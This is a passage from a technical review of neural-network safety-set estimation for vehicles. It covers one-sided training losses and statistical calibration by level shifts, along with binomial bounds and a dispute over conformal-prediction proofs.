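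In the problem of two cars passing at a bottleneck, dividing the horizon into windows contributed most to the policy's success rate, which fell from 99.7% to 9.3% when a single network covered the whole horizon. The rate fell to 66% without the correction against simulated runs, and to 86% without the extra weight on false-safe states.

The new method gained little on the publisher-subscriber systems, which have no sharp creases. It marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful states as successful in 40 dimensions and 2.1% in 80, compared with 2.6% and 2.1% for the 2025 method. The number of variables therefore seems to matter less than the shape of the boundary and the length of the horizon. The new method also introduces some error by considering only extreme control settings, but for one vehicle without disturbances this error is on the cautious side.

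### Why a nearly perfect fit can still be too high

The causes so far are failures to fit the equation. Jang and Xiao argue that even a network that fits it almost everywhere can be wrong, and always in the same direction. Their proposition makes these assumptions:

- The task is pure avoidance, and there is no disturbance.
- The learned value has no jumps and its slopes are bounded, though it may have creases.
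- It meets the end condition exactly.
- It satisfies the equation, as an equality, "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on sets of zero volume such as creases.

Under these assumptions, the learned value is nowhere below the true one. It may be equal to it or higher.

An invented example shows how it can be higher. A vehicle flies toward an endless wall at a constant 1 m/s. It can't slow down, but it can slide sideways at up to 1 m/s. Let z be its distance from the wall and y its sideways position. Sliding doesn't help, so the true value is V = z − τ. Now consider the function

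W = z − min(τ, |y|).

W describes a vehicle that could stop instantly on reaching the line y = 0, which is impossible. Yet W satisfies the equation everywhere except on its creases. Near the line, W = z − |y|. Sliding toward the line raises W at 1 m/s, flying toward the wall lowers it at 1 m/s, and W does not depend on the time left, so the second term of the equation is zero. With two seconds left, a vehicle on the line and 1 m from the wall has a true value of −1, but W is 1.

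If W instead dipped below the true value near the line, the error would show up in the equation. The vehicle could raise its value by sliding away, so H would be too large throughout the dip. The asymmetry arises because H takes the maximum over the controls, which makes it a convex function of the slopes. A disturbance adds a minimum, which can destroy the convexity, so the proposition doesn't cover wind or hostile aircraft.

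A real network is smooth, so it has to round off the crease at y = 0. At the top of the crease the sideways slope is zero, and the second term of the equation falls to −1. If the rounded strip is 1 cm wide in a state space 10 m wide, only one random sample in a thousand lands there, and the strip adds at most 0.001 to the average loss. But the vehicle stays in the strip for its whole run, because W's policy steers it to the line and keeps it there. Jang and Xiao prove that the violations along such a run must add up to at least the overestimate. In the example, a violation of 1 m/s for two seconds adds up to 2 m, which is exactly the overestimate.

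It is less clear how often this happens in trained networks. The proposition concerns an almost perfect fit, and ordinary fitting errors can exclude safe states as well as include unsafe ones, as Jang and Xiao's own illustration of DeepReach shows. They cite collisions that occurred with DeepReach networks they trained separately for each scene. With 20 times as much training, the share of scenes with false-safe states fell from seven in eight to zero, while the highest collision rate rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. Since the longer-trained networks had no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance, their collisions may just as well come from poor control near the boundary.

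### Keeping the value below the truth

Jang and Xiao replace the equality with two inequalities. The learned value W must never exceed l(x), and H − ∂W/∂τ must be at least zero wherever W marks a state as safe. Any function that meets both conditions marks no unsafe state as safe. When the vehicle starts in a state marked safe and follows the policy induced by W, W changes at the rate H − ∂W/∂τ, so it never decreases. Because l is at least as large as W, the vehicle never enters the failure region.

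A function that marks everything as unsafe would also meet the conditions, so the loss rewards high values as well as penalising violations. Training begins with the ordinary equality loss and switches to the inequalities halfway through. The inequality loss requires H − ∂W/∂τ to be at least 0.02, rather than zero, to leave room for small errors. A search also looks for the obstacle arrangements with the worst violations and adds them to the training data. This cut the violation rate from 0.22% to 0.08% on arrangements the network had not seen.

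The network handles changing obstacles without retraining. Its input includes only the obstacles close enough to matter within the horizon, up to six at a time, each represented as a disk or sphere. If there are more than six, it merges neighbouring obstacles into larger disks that cover them, which can make safe states look unsafe but not the reverse.

A network trained with the equality loss throughout had some false-safe states and led to collisions in 0.14% of runs in its worst setting. The one-sided version had neither, but it missed 0.89% of the safe set, compared with 0.69% for the equality version.

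Givens and colleagues use a similar one-sided loss that also covers disturbances. They found that without a term that keeps the value close to equality, their network marked every state as unsafe. With that term, the learned value was at or below the true value at 96% of states in the three-variable problem and 99% in the six-variable problem. A level shift can produce part of this improvement. When they raised DeepReach's threshold until both networks missed 1% of the unsafe states in the six-variable problem, the two unsafe sets had nearly the same volume. In the three-variable problem, the one-sided network's set was 2% smaller. The difference was larger when the networks were used as filters. To eliminate collisions in the three-variable problem, a shifted DeepReach filter had to override the normal controller 60% to 80% more often than the one-sided network did.

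### The car test and the level shift

Jang and Xiao's main test uses a Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed and can only steer. It has three state variables, so they could check every claim against a grid solution. They tested twelve kinds of scene, which differed in the number, size and arrangement of obstacles. In each of up to eight scenes per kind, they ran the car from 2,000 claimed states.

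In the nine kinds of scene with at most six obstacles in range, their network had no collisions and no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance, and it recovered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the safe set. All six competitors had false-safe states in at least some scenes. Four of them, HJRNO, OCR, ORN-CBF and certFNO, are networks that learn from grid solutions. PCR+ExactBC learns from the equation as an equality, with the exact end condition. Template composition stores the value for a single obstacle and takes the lowest value over all obstacles. It fails for the same reason as splitting a three-aircraft problem into pairs, because each obstacle may be avoidable on its own even when no single manoeuvre avoids them all.

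Before calibration, several competing methods recovered more of the safe set than Jang and Xiao's network, partly because those methods erred toward classifying states as safe. Jang and Xiao then applied Lin and Bansal's level shift to every method, with the same ε of 0.1% and 75,683 tests. The table shows the effect in scenes with 36 obstacles and 6.5 times the training area.

| Method | Recovery before shift | Recovery after shift | Highest collision rate in the nine kinds of scene |
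|---|---|---|---|
| HJRNO | 99.5% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| OCR | 99.4% | 78.9% | 1.1% |
| ORN-CBF | 98.8% | 49.6% | 2.7% |
| Template composition | 98.5% | 84.4% | 1.1% |
| Jang and Xiao | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0% |
| PCR+ExactBC | 94.4% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| certFNO | 59.3% | 26.6% | 1.2% |

Their network moved from fifth place to first and needed no shift in eight of the twelve kinds of scene. Its recovery rises slightly in the table because the two columns cover different scenes. Because the shift is uniform, a competing method with only a few failing states can still lose most of its set. Even the grid solution fell from 100% to 95.2% because of its few collisions at the boundary. A method that builds in its own margin therefore scores better on recovery after the shift.

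The comparison has weaknesses. The calibrated figures for these large scenes come from only two of them, and Jang and Xiao ran their own method three times but each competitor once. PCR+ExactBC, OCR and ORN-CBF also had less than half as much training time as their method. Equality training did well when it had only one scene to learn. In scenes made of disks, DeepReach networks trained for 48 minutes per scene kept 99.5% of the safe set after the shift, and Jang and Xiao's network kept 99.4%. With rectangular obstacles, which must be covered with disks for their network, DeepReach kept 98.8% and theirs kept 92.9%. Their method's main advantage is that one network serves many scenes.

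### The quadrotor test

The second test uses a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spheres. No grid solution exists, so recovery is measured against the reference set that Jang and Xiao built by searching for escapes. The sparse and dense scenes are 8 m by 8 m rooms, the same size as in training. Sparse scenes have up to six spheres, and dense scenes have 10 to 14. The large room is 24 m by 24 m and has 41 to 59 spheres. The last column shows how much of the state space each method still classified as safe after the level shift.

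| Scene | Method | Recovery | Collisions, all claimed states | Collisions, within 0.5 m of a sphere | Claimed after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | PCR+ExactBC | 99.8% | 0.11% | 1.3% | 91.5% |
| Sparse | Jang and Xiao | 99.6% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 89.1% |
| Dense | PCR+ExactBC | 98.8% | 0.49% | 2.0% | 60.9% |
| Dense | Jang and Xiao | 85.8% | 0.13% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| Large | PCR+ExactBC | 98.0% | 0.16% | 1.1% | 68.5% |
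| Large | Jang and Xiao | 96.9% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 78.1% |

Both networks collided far more often from states close to a sphere, as one would expect if the errors lie near the boundary. An average over the whole claimed set hides most of this risk. Jang and Xiao's network had the lower collision rate everywhere, but the ranking after the shift did not reverse as it had for the car. PCR+ExactBC kept the larger set in the sparse and dense scenes and had the smaller one only in the large room, so a low average collision rate evidently doesn't guarantee a small shift.

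Jang and Xiao trained a DeepReach network for the large room alone. This is the network mentioned earlier, whose policy crashed from 13% of the states it classified as safe, although only 0.7% of those states lay outside the reference safe set. They gave it the same amount of training as for the small rooms, but it had to cover an area nearly nine times as large. Its slopes were too inaccurate for the policy to steer by, and after the level shift it classified only 4% of the state space as safe.

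Jang and Xiao's method is weakest in crowded scenes. In the dense quadrotor scenes, merging produced spheres larger than any in training in 59% of cases. For the car, recovery fell to 86% with eight obstacles and 88% in cluttered scenes. One cluttered scene contained 784 false-safe grid points, about one in 100,000. All of them involved merged disks outside the training range, and a check on the network's inputs flagged every one.

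The method also works only for avoidance, because whether a vehicle can reach a target may depend on things far outside the area that the network reads. Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness. Their network would have no false-safe states if it met the inequalities everywhere, but they only train it to meet them and check samples. In new scenes like those used for training, the quadrotor network still violated the second inequality at 3 to 7 of every 100,000 claimed states.

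## Moving the boundary until no tested state fails

A batch of tests may find no failures because it is too small. The 100 tests of the drone's claimed set, for example, had about one chance in five of missing every false-safe state. When a test fails, the engineer has to decide how far to move the boundary, because removing only the failing state would leave its untested neighbours in the set. In the first of their two methods, Lin and Bansal move the boundary past the worst failure found, test the smaller set with a new batch, and repeat until a whole batch passes.

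### The ideal shift

The method searches for δ, the highest learned value of any state from which the induced policy fails. Every state with a learned value above δ is safe, because the policy succeeds from it.

No smaller uniform shift works if the policy has to succeed from every claimed state. The shift can still be larger than needed to exclude the unsafe states, because another controller might succeed where the policy fails. For example, under the policy that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, the drone just touches the wall when it starts 12.5 m away at 10 m/s. If the network is accurate apart from small ripples, the learned value there is 2.5 m. A shift of 2.5 m removes 15% of the safe set, but the policy fails from only a third of the states removed.

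Searching for δ with an optimiser is unreliable because both the learned value and the policy value can have many peaks. Lin and Bansal estimate δ from random states instead.

### The algorithm

1. Start with no threshold, so that the claimed set is the whole state space.
2. Draw N random states from the current claimed set and run the policy from each.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failing states. Discard every state at or below it, and go back to step 2 with new random states.
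4. If no run fails, stop. The final claimed set is every state above the threshold.

The engineer also sets a maximum number of rounds, M, and the guarantee applies only if the algorithm stops before reaching it. Because the first batch comes from the whole state space, the threshold can end up below zero.

For the drone's network, the ideal shift is 0.3 m. With 1,000 tests per round, a typical calibration might go like this:

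| Round | States drawn from | Failures | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the whole state space | 167 | 0.28 m |
| 2 | learned values above 0.28 m | 1 | 0.293 m |
| 3 | learned values above 0.293 m | 0 | none, stop |

The first batch produces most of the correction, because some of its 167 failures lie very close to the true boundary. The final threshold is 7 mm too low, so 0.04% of the claimed set is false-safe. An estimated threshold can never exceed δ, because every failure used to estimate it has a learned value of δ or less. Sampling errors therefore always leave the claimed set slightly too large.

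Lin and Bansal report that the algorithm usually stops within three or four rounds. It continues only if each new batch contains a failure with a higher value than any in the batch before, and a long run of such increases is unlikely. For the drone, about 81% of calibrations would end by the third round and 95% by the fourth, whether each batch had 1,000 tests or 75,683.

### How many tests a round needs

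For a violation rate ε and confidence 1 − β, Lin and Bansal require

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, ln(1/β) is 36.84. Adding 1 gives 37.84, and multiplying by 2/0.001 = 2,000 gives 75,683 after rounding up.

The formula comes from the scenario approach, in which an engineer optimises a design against a random sample of situations and then bounds how often it will fail in others. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives the condition N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is the number of quantities the engineer optimises. In one of the paper's examples, the engineer chooses two controller settings and a performance bound, so d is 3, and needs 5,206 samples for ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

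Calibration optimises only the threshold, so d is 1. Each failing state requires the threshold to be at least as high as that state's learned value, which is a simple constraint however complicated the network or the vehicle is. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a single car with three variables and a group of three cars with nine both need 75,683 tests per round, although simulating the group takes more computation.

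A shorter argument covers the final batch. Suppose the policy fails from more than a share ε of the claimed set. Each random test then passes with probability below 1 − ε, so all N pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1%, that bound falls below 10⁻¹⁶ at 36,823 tests. Lin and Bansal's formula therefore requires about twice as many tests as necessary. With 75,683 tests and no failure, an engineer could state an ε of 0.05% at the same confidence.

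### Wrong passes over several rounds

A wrong pass happens when more than a fraction ε of the states in a claimed set fail but the tested batch includes none of them. The probability of a wrong pass is at most β in any one round, so the probability of at least one over M rounds is at most Mβ. With ten rounds and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this bound is 10⁻¹⁵, which is still negligible.

This calculation requires new states in every round. Once the threshold has risen to the highest failure in a batch, all the states from that batch still in the claimed set have already passed, so running them again gives no new evidence. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) sets the same requirement for a broad family of procedures that propose, test and correct a design. It also proves that the probabilities of wrong passes add up in this way.

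In their proof, Lin and Bansal apply the scenario theorem to the last batch and state a confidence of 1 − β, without adjusting for the earlier rounds. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) adapt the algorithm in *From Global to Local*. They explicitly treat the earlier rounds as constructing the set and only the last one as verifying it, and they leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work. The bound Mβ provides that guarantee if M is fixed in advance.

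Keeping construction and verification apart can also give a tighter bound. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 simulated runs to estimate the set of states that a six-variable quadrotor could reach after five seconds. Building the set from 1,000 runs and testing it on the other 2,000 guaranteed an ε of 1.9%. Building it from all 3,000 and deriving the bound from those same runs gave an ε of 5.1%. The first calculation took less than a minute and the second about five and a half hours.

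The number of rounds matters more when β is large. Deglurkar and colleagues tested Lin and Bansal's method on their drone race with ε = 5% and β = 10%. At that β, three rounds would allow up to a 30% chance of a wrong pass. The actual risk would be much lower because the formula requires more tests than necessary. With its 133 tests per round, a set in which 5% of states fail would pass a round only about once in 900 attempts.

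An engineer who wants a total risk of β can use β/M in the formula. For ten rounds with Lin and Bansal's settings, this adds 4,605 tests to each round, or 6%. Alamo and colleagues avoid setting a maximum by reducing the permitted risk each round, so the total never exceeds β. Their formula would require 37,340 tests in the first round and 40,112 in the fourth. Both figures are well below 75,683 because their formula for batches without failures has no factor of two.

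### Experiments with cars and a rocket

Lin and Bansal first tried the method on a network they had deliberately undertrained, for 8,000 epochs instead of the usual 100,000. It represented a Dubins car travelling at 0.6 m/s near a round obstacle of radius 0.25 m. Calibration took four rounds and ended with a threshold of 0.3728 m, so a state counted as safe only if its predicted clearance was larger than the obstacle's radius. In the cross-sections that Lin and Bansal compared with a grid solution, the corrected unsafe region covered the whole true one.

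The errors were concentrated near a heading of π, where the uncorrected unsafe region was too small. At other headings the network was nearly accurate, but the shift enlarged the unsafe region there too. The location of the errors may be related to how the network represented heading. The angles π and −π are the same direction, and Lin and Bansal mention accounting for this only when describing the better network they trained next.

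That second network was trained for the full 100,000 epochs. Calibration gave a threshold of −0.0016 m, which enlarged the claimed set very slightly. Lin and Bansal interpret the negative threshold as a sign that the network was conservative, but their validation results cast some doubt on this. They found failures above −0.0016 m, so the ideal threshold must be higher and could be positive.

In the third network's task, the same car had to reach the circle instead of avoiding it. The learned set extended just past the true boundary, and calibration removed 10% of the set. For three cars avoiding one another, calibration removed 26%. Before calibration, some runs from the claimed set ended with two cars closer than the collision distance. The distances plotted after calibration showed no such runs. Lin and Bansal suggest that calibration removed more in this case because learning is less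 accurate in higher dimensions. That is plausible, but the amount removed depends on the single worst failure found, so it is weak evidence of the network's average accuracy.

The last system, a rocket with six state variables, had to reach a landing zone. It did so in all twenty runs from random states in the calibrated set.

Lin and Bansal validated four of the calibrated sets with a million new states each:

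| System | Failures per million | Times below ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, undertrained network | 3 | 333 |
| Dubins car, well-trained network | 32 | 31 |
| Three cars | 5 | 200 |
| Rocket | 5 | 200 |

The guarantee held in every case, with measured failure rates far below ε because the confidence level is very high. If exactly 0.1% of a set's states failed, a batch of 75,683 would contain about 76 failures on average, but a set has a reasonable chance of passing only if the expected number is one or two. At 32 failures per million, the expected number is 2.4, and a batch would contain no failures about 9% of the time.

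The undertrained network had the lowest failure rate, probably because the large shift left a wide margin at most headings, so that only the worst heading still had failing states near the boundary. The well-trained network's boundary lay close to the true one everywhere, so small errors could cause failures in more places. A low failure rate after calibration is therefore not evidence of a good network.

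Lin and Bansal propose using the size of the shift to measure quality, especially for comparing networks when no true solution is available. This works only if the networks' learned values have the same scale. Multiplying every output of a network by ten would multiply the shift by ten without changing the calibrated set. The share of the state space that remains in the set after calibration doesn't depend on scale.

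### The cost of one shift everywhere

Suppose the drone's network is exact up to 9 m/s and 0.3 m too high above that speed. The worst failing state still has a learned value of 0.3 m, so the ideal shift is still 0.3 m. This shift removes a strip of unsafe states above 9 m/s that is 0.3 m deep and 1 m/s wide, with an area of 0.3. It also removes an equally deep strip of safe states at lower speeds, which is 9 m/s wide and so has nine times the area, 2.7.

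A very small group of errors can have the same effect. Suppose a pocket of failing states with high learned values makes up one in 100,000 states of the claimed set. A batch of 75,683 tests has a 53% chance of including a state from that pocket. If it does, the threshold jumps and the vehicle may lose much of its safe set. Otherwise the set keeps its size, and the guarantee still holds because the pocket is far smaller than ε. Two engineers who calibrate the same network could therefore get very different sets because they drew different random samples.

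Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a batch more likely to include a state from the pocket. In their later paper, Lin and Bansal describe the method as highly sensitive to such outliers and note that more tests can only verify a smaller set with a stricter ε. They instead accept a few failures and calculate a weaker bound from the number observed.

### Separate shifts for groups of states

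Another remedy is to divide the state space into groups and run the algorithm separately in each. If at most a share ε of the claimed states fail in each group, then at most a share ε fail overall. The probability of a wrong pass adds up over groups as well as rounds, so ten groups with up to M rounds each have a total risk of at most 10Mβ.

How much this helps depends on the grouping. For the drone's network with errors only above 9 m/s, four choices give these results:

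| Grouping | Ideal shifts | Safe area lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 m everywhere | 2.7 |
| By speed, divided at 9 m/s | 0 below, 0.3 m above | 0 |
| By speed, divided at 5 m/s | 0 below, 0.3 m above | 1.2 |
| By distance, divided at 10 m | 0.3 m near the wall, none farther away | 2.7 |

Dividing by distance recovers nothing, because the whole boundary of the safe set lies within 10 m of the wall, so its accurate and inaccurate parts end up in the same group. In this example an engineer can see where the errors are, but with nine or thirteen variables there may be no obvious place to divide the space.

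Lin and Bansal therefore let data determine the groups. They ran the undertrained car's policy from a million random states and trained a second, simpler network to predict the outcomes, which took an hour. They then grouped the states by dividing the network's predictions into ten ranges, and calibrated each group separately. States near the troublesome heading could then have a larger shift than the others. The recovered safe set was 35% larger than with a single shift.

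The guarantee holds even if the second network is inaccurate, because the tests still check the claimed states in every group. But if the network puts a badly misjudged state in a group of otherwise accurate ones, the algorithm may have to shift the boundary for that whole group, which excludes some safe states. The engineer must also fix the groups before calibration and test on new states, because the million training states helped determine the groups.

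The improvement also takes many more simulations. With a single shift, four rounds took about 303,000 runs. If each of the ten groups also took four rounds, they would need about three million runs on top of the million training runs, which would be thirteen times as many for 35% more space. Lin and Bansal tried grouping only on the undertrained car, whose errors were large and concentrated in one place. The well-trained car lost nothing to calibration, so grouping could hardly have helped it. They left the choice of groups to future work and used a single shift in all their other experiments.

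Within each group, the boundary still has to follow a contour of the learned value. Deglurkar and colleagues avoid this limit by relearning the set's shape from selected tests, and Smith and colleagues avoid it by adding small tested regions to a cautious set. In their version of the drone race, Smith and colleagues first calculate a coarse set for the whole space. When the drone is outside this set, their program places a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates 158 runs from random states in the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failing state closest to the centre, then tests again with new states. A ball that passes becomes an extra region where the drone may rely on its learned policy.

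This local search takes 47 milliseconds on average, less than half of the drone's 0.1-second control step. To make it that fast, Smith and colleagues accept a violation rate of ε = 10%, one hundred times Lin and Bansal's, with β = 0.1%. A single failure can also remove much of a ball's volume, 72% if the ball spans all twelve state variables and the failure is at 90% of its radius. But that loss affects only one ball, whereas a single failure under a uniform shift can move the boundary everywhere.

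## Accepting some failed tests to keep a larger set

When the boundary has to move past every failing state, a single failure can greatly shrink a vehicle's safe set. Lin and Bansal's second method leaves the boundary where it is. The engineer picks a claimed set, draws N random states from it, runs the induced policy from each and counts the failures, k. A higher k weakens the guarantee but doesn't shrink the set.

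A single failure in a batch of 75,683 tests raises ε only from 0.049% to 0.054%, with β = 10⁻¹⁶ in both cases.

### From a count of failures to a bound

The engineer must fix the claimed set before drawing the test states. Let p be the share of its states from which the policy fails. The engineer doesn't know p, but it is a fixed number, and each test fails with probability p independently of the others. The probability of k failures or fewer in N tests is therefore

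F(k; N, p) = Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of N, and each term is the probability of exactly i failures. F falls as p rises, because a low count is less likely when more states fail. The engineer reports the smallest ε for which

F(k; N, ε) ≤ β.

This bound is wrong only if p is larger than ε. In that case F(k; N, p), the probability of k or fewer failures, is below β. Let k* be the highest count for which F(k*; N, p) is below β. The bound can be wrong only when the batch produces k* failures or fewer, which has probability F(k*; N, p) < β. This holds for every p, so the engineer can wait until the tests are finished and calculate ε from the observed k.

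Statisticians call this bound the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, after a 1934 paper. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply it to simulated robots and note that no method can improve on it without adding randomness. They also tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by calculating it 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs. With β = 20%, the bound held in at least 80% of the repetitions, as expected.

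For the drone network that overestimates the value by 0.3 m, false-safe states make up 1.6% of the claimed set. A batch of 1,000 tests would typically contain about 16 failures, which gives ε = 2.8% at β = 1%. A batch of 100,000 would contain about 1,570, which gives ε = 1.66%. More tests bring the bound closer to the true share, but it falls below that share only in the rare batches that β allows for.

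With no failures, the sum has a single term and the condition reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the same condition that applies to the final batch of the iterative method. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 36,823 tests, compared with 75,683 under Lin and Bansal's earlier formula. The table gives the number of tests for other settings.

| ε | β | No failures | 1 failure | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
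| 5% | 5% | 59 | 93 | 336 |
| 1% | 1% | 459 | 662 | 2,010 |
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,666 | 4,038 | 6,314 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,603 | 6,636 | 20,140 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36,823 | 40,549 | 63,374 |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁶ | 368,396 | 405,668 | 633,972 |

Allowing some failures increases the number of tests by a smaller proportion when β is very small, because most of the tests are needed to reach the confidence level even with no failures. Allowing ten failures takes 72% more tests than allowing none at β = 10⁻¹⁶, but more than four times as many at β = 1%. At ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the exact condition allows 16 failures in a batch of 75,683 tests.

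Larger batches also reduce sampling uncertainty, so the measured failure rate can be closer to ε. Ten failures in 63,374 tests give a measured rate of 0.016%, well below the guaranteed ε of 0.1%. With 206,996 tests, an engineer can accept 100 failures, a measured rate of 0.048%, and still state the same ε.

Some papers use simpler formulas that require more tests than necessary. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) uses N ≥ (2/ε)(k + ln(1/β)). For ten failures at ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this formula requires 93,683 tests, while the exact condition requires 63,374. In their drone race, Smith and colleagues use the older formula for tests without failures, so each local search simulates 158 runs when the exact condition requires only 66. The difference matters for a search that has to finish within a tenth of a second, and a computer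 can solve the exact condition in advance.

None of these numbers account for errors in the simulator. Vincent and colleagues show that if the vehicle could fail from a larger share of states in reality than in simulation, the engineer has to add the largest possible difference to ε. Adding only 0.1 percentage points would double a bound of 0.1%, so at this level of ε the accuracy of the simulator probably matters more than the number of tests.

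### Two other routes to the same bound

Lin and Bansal derived their condition twice, once from scenario optimisation and once from conformal prediction, rather than from the argument above. Both methods give every test state a score and are used to find a level that few new scores will exceed. Here the score is the policy value with its sign reversed, so failing states have scores of zero or more and the worst failures have the highest scores.

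In scenario optimisation, which is also the source of the iterative method's formula, the engineer looks for the smallest level g that no sampled score exceeds, but may now discard k of the N samples to get a lower g. Lin and Bansal discard exactly the k states from which the policy failed. All the remaining scores are negative, so g is negative too, and the policy succeeds from any new state that scores g or less.

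Split conformal prediction comes from statistics and machine learning, where people use it to put error margins around a model's output. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Choose an error rate α.
2. Score N new examples that played no part in training the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.
4. Predict that the next example will score no higher than this.

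The prediction is right with probability at least 1 − α. With N = 99 and α = 5%, for example, the method takes the 95th lowest score and ignores the four above it, as scenario optimisation does when it discards four samples.

The binomial condition appears in both for the following reason. Suppose k is fixed in advance and the level is the highest score left after discarding the k highest. The worst states are the share ε of all states with the highest scores. If at least k + 1 test states are among them, the level is the score of one of these worst states, and at most a share ε of all states score higher. The level is too low only if k or fewer test states are among the worst, which has probability F(k; N, ε). O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that this is exact, not just an upper bound, when no two scores are equal.

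By the same argument, the share of states that score at or below the level follows a Beta distribution over repeated batches, with parameters N − k and k + 1. The mean is (N − k)/(N + 1), roughly the share of tests kept, and the distribution gets narrower as N grows.

The 1 − α in basic conformal prediction is the average coverage over all the batches an engineer might have drawn, and a particular batch often does worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 examples and α = 5%, the level covers less than 95% of new cases in 43.6% of batches. A vehicle flies with one calibrated set, so its engineer needs a guarantee for the batch actually drawn. "Training-conditional" conformal prediction provides one by discarding fewer scores, with k set to the largest number for which F(k; N, ε) ≤ β.

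Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on an estimate of the states a chaotic oscillator can reach. With 1,047 samples and a 5% error rate, basic conformal prediction left 51 samples out of the set, and a scenario program with β = 10⁻⁹ left out six. The conformal set shrank by 3.2 units of volume and the scenario set by 0.2.

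### The dispute over the conformal proof

In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that conformal prediction gives no valid safety guarantee when engineers use it to bound a failure rate. They criticize Lin and Bansal's proof and a remark by Vincent and colleagues that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper-Pearson limit when each test either passes or fails.

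One objection is that Lin and Bansal set α = (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures, although the conformal theorem requires the engineer to choose α before seeing the scores. O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the same objection to the scenario proof, which requires the engineer to fix the number of discarded samples in advance.

The other objection is that the theorem guarantees only that a conformal prediction will be right often enough, and a useless prediction can meet that guarantee. Coppola and Mazo illustrate this with two tests. If at least one passes, the method predicts that the next state will pass. If both fail, it predicts "pass or fail", which is always right. For any number E between 0 and 1, the theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least E², the prediction is right for at least a fraction 1 − E of new states.

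Suppose the policy fails from 95% of states and E is 90%. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 81%, a prediction that is right for at least 10% of states. In about 90% of batches, both tests fail and the method makes the empty prediction "pass or fail", which satisfies the guarantee. In the other 10% or so, it predicts a pass, which is right for only 5% of states. An engineer who took that prediction as evidence that at most 90% of states fail would be wrong every time. Coppola and Mazo also simulated 99 values of E, with 50,000 pairs of tests for each. When the failure rate was slightly above E, the theorem held only because of the empty predictions.

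The objections are correct about the proof, but they don't change Lin and Bansal's numbers. In the example, the engineer makes the false claim in about 10% of batches, and a confidence of 81% allows false claims in up to 19%. The claim "at most 90%" is the Clopper-Pearson limit for one failure in two tests at β = 19%. The binomial argument holds when the engineer learns k only from the tests, and it leads to the same condition that Lin and Bansal use. Coppola and Mazo themselves recommend binomial intervals for this purpose and give Clopper-Pearson as a valid example.

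The Beta distribution does need a different reading, however. Lin and Bansal describe the safe share of their claimed set as following it. In conformal prediction the level moves with the data, so the share below it is random. Lin and Bansal's claimed set is fixed before the tests, so its safe share is a single unknown number and only k is random. (A Bayesian who considers every safe share equally likely beforehand would end up with nearly the same curve, with parameters N − k + 1 and k + 1, as a description of what the tests say about that number.)

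Dietrich and colleagues accept the objection about timing and repair the conformal proof. In N tests, the number of failed tests can take N + 1 values, from zero to N. If the engineer proves a separate conformal statement for each value, using β/(N + 1) in place of β, all the statements hold together with confidence 1 − β, including the one for the number that occurs. This repair makes the bound looser than the binomial bound. For the oscillator, with β = 10⁻⁹ and 1,500 tests, the repaired bound averaged 2.80% over 50 trials, and the binomial bound averaged 2.26%. With 15,000 tests, the averages were 0.84% and 0.73%. An engineer who only wants to know how often a fixed set fails therefore has no reason to use the conformal version.

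This choice of α is still in use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025), published nine months after the critique, uses it to certify a learned safety filter.

### Three cars with 731 failures

Lin and Bansal tried the method on a nine-dimensional problem in which three cars avoid one another. The iterative method had lost 26% of the learned set on this problem. The cars drive at 0.6 m/s, and any two collide if they come within 0.25 m of each other.

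They used β = 10⁻¹⁶ and reported one count in detail, 731 failures in 3,684,118 tests. This is the fewest tests for which a batch without failures gives ε = 0.001%, or 99.999% safety. The set with that guarantee filled 0.56 of the state space, while the larger set that allowed the 731 failures filled 0.81 and was 99.974% safe.

The 731 failures are 0.0198% of the tests. The binomial condition then gives an ε of about 0.0265%, very close to the level reported for the larger set. The measured failure rate makes up three quarters of this ε, and the rest is the margin needed for near-certainty. At 90% confidence, Lin and Bansal calculate a safety level of 99.979%, so accepting a much lower confidence improves the bound by only 0.005 to 0.006 percentage points.

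In another experiment on the same problem, a set with ε = 0.01% filled 0.782 of the space. If the network was the same, nearly all of the gain came from raising ε from 0.001% to 0.01%, and raising it further to 0.026% added only about 0.03. An engineer should therefore plot the volume against ε before choosing ε, because a small increase may gain as much volume as a large one.

Extra tests stop enlarging the set once its true failure rate approaches ε. At a target of 99.968%, Lin and Bansal saw the certified volume grow with the number of tests and then level off. After that, only a better learned value can enlarge the set.

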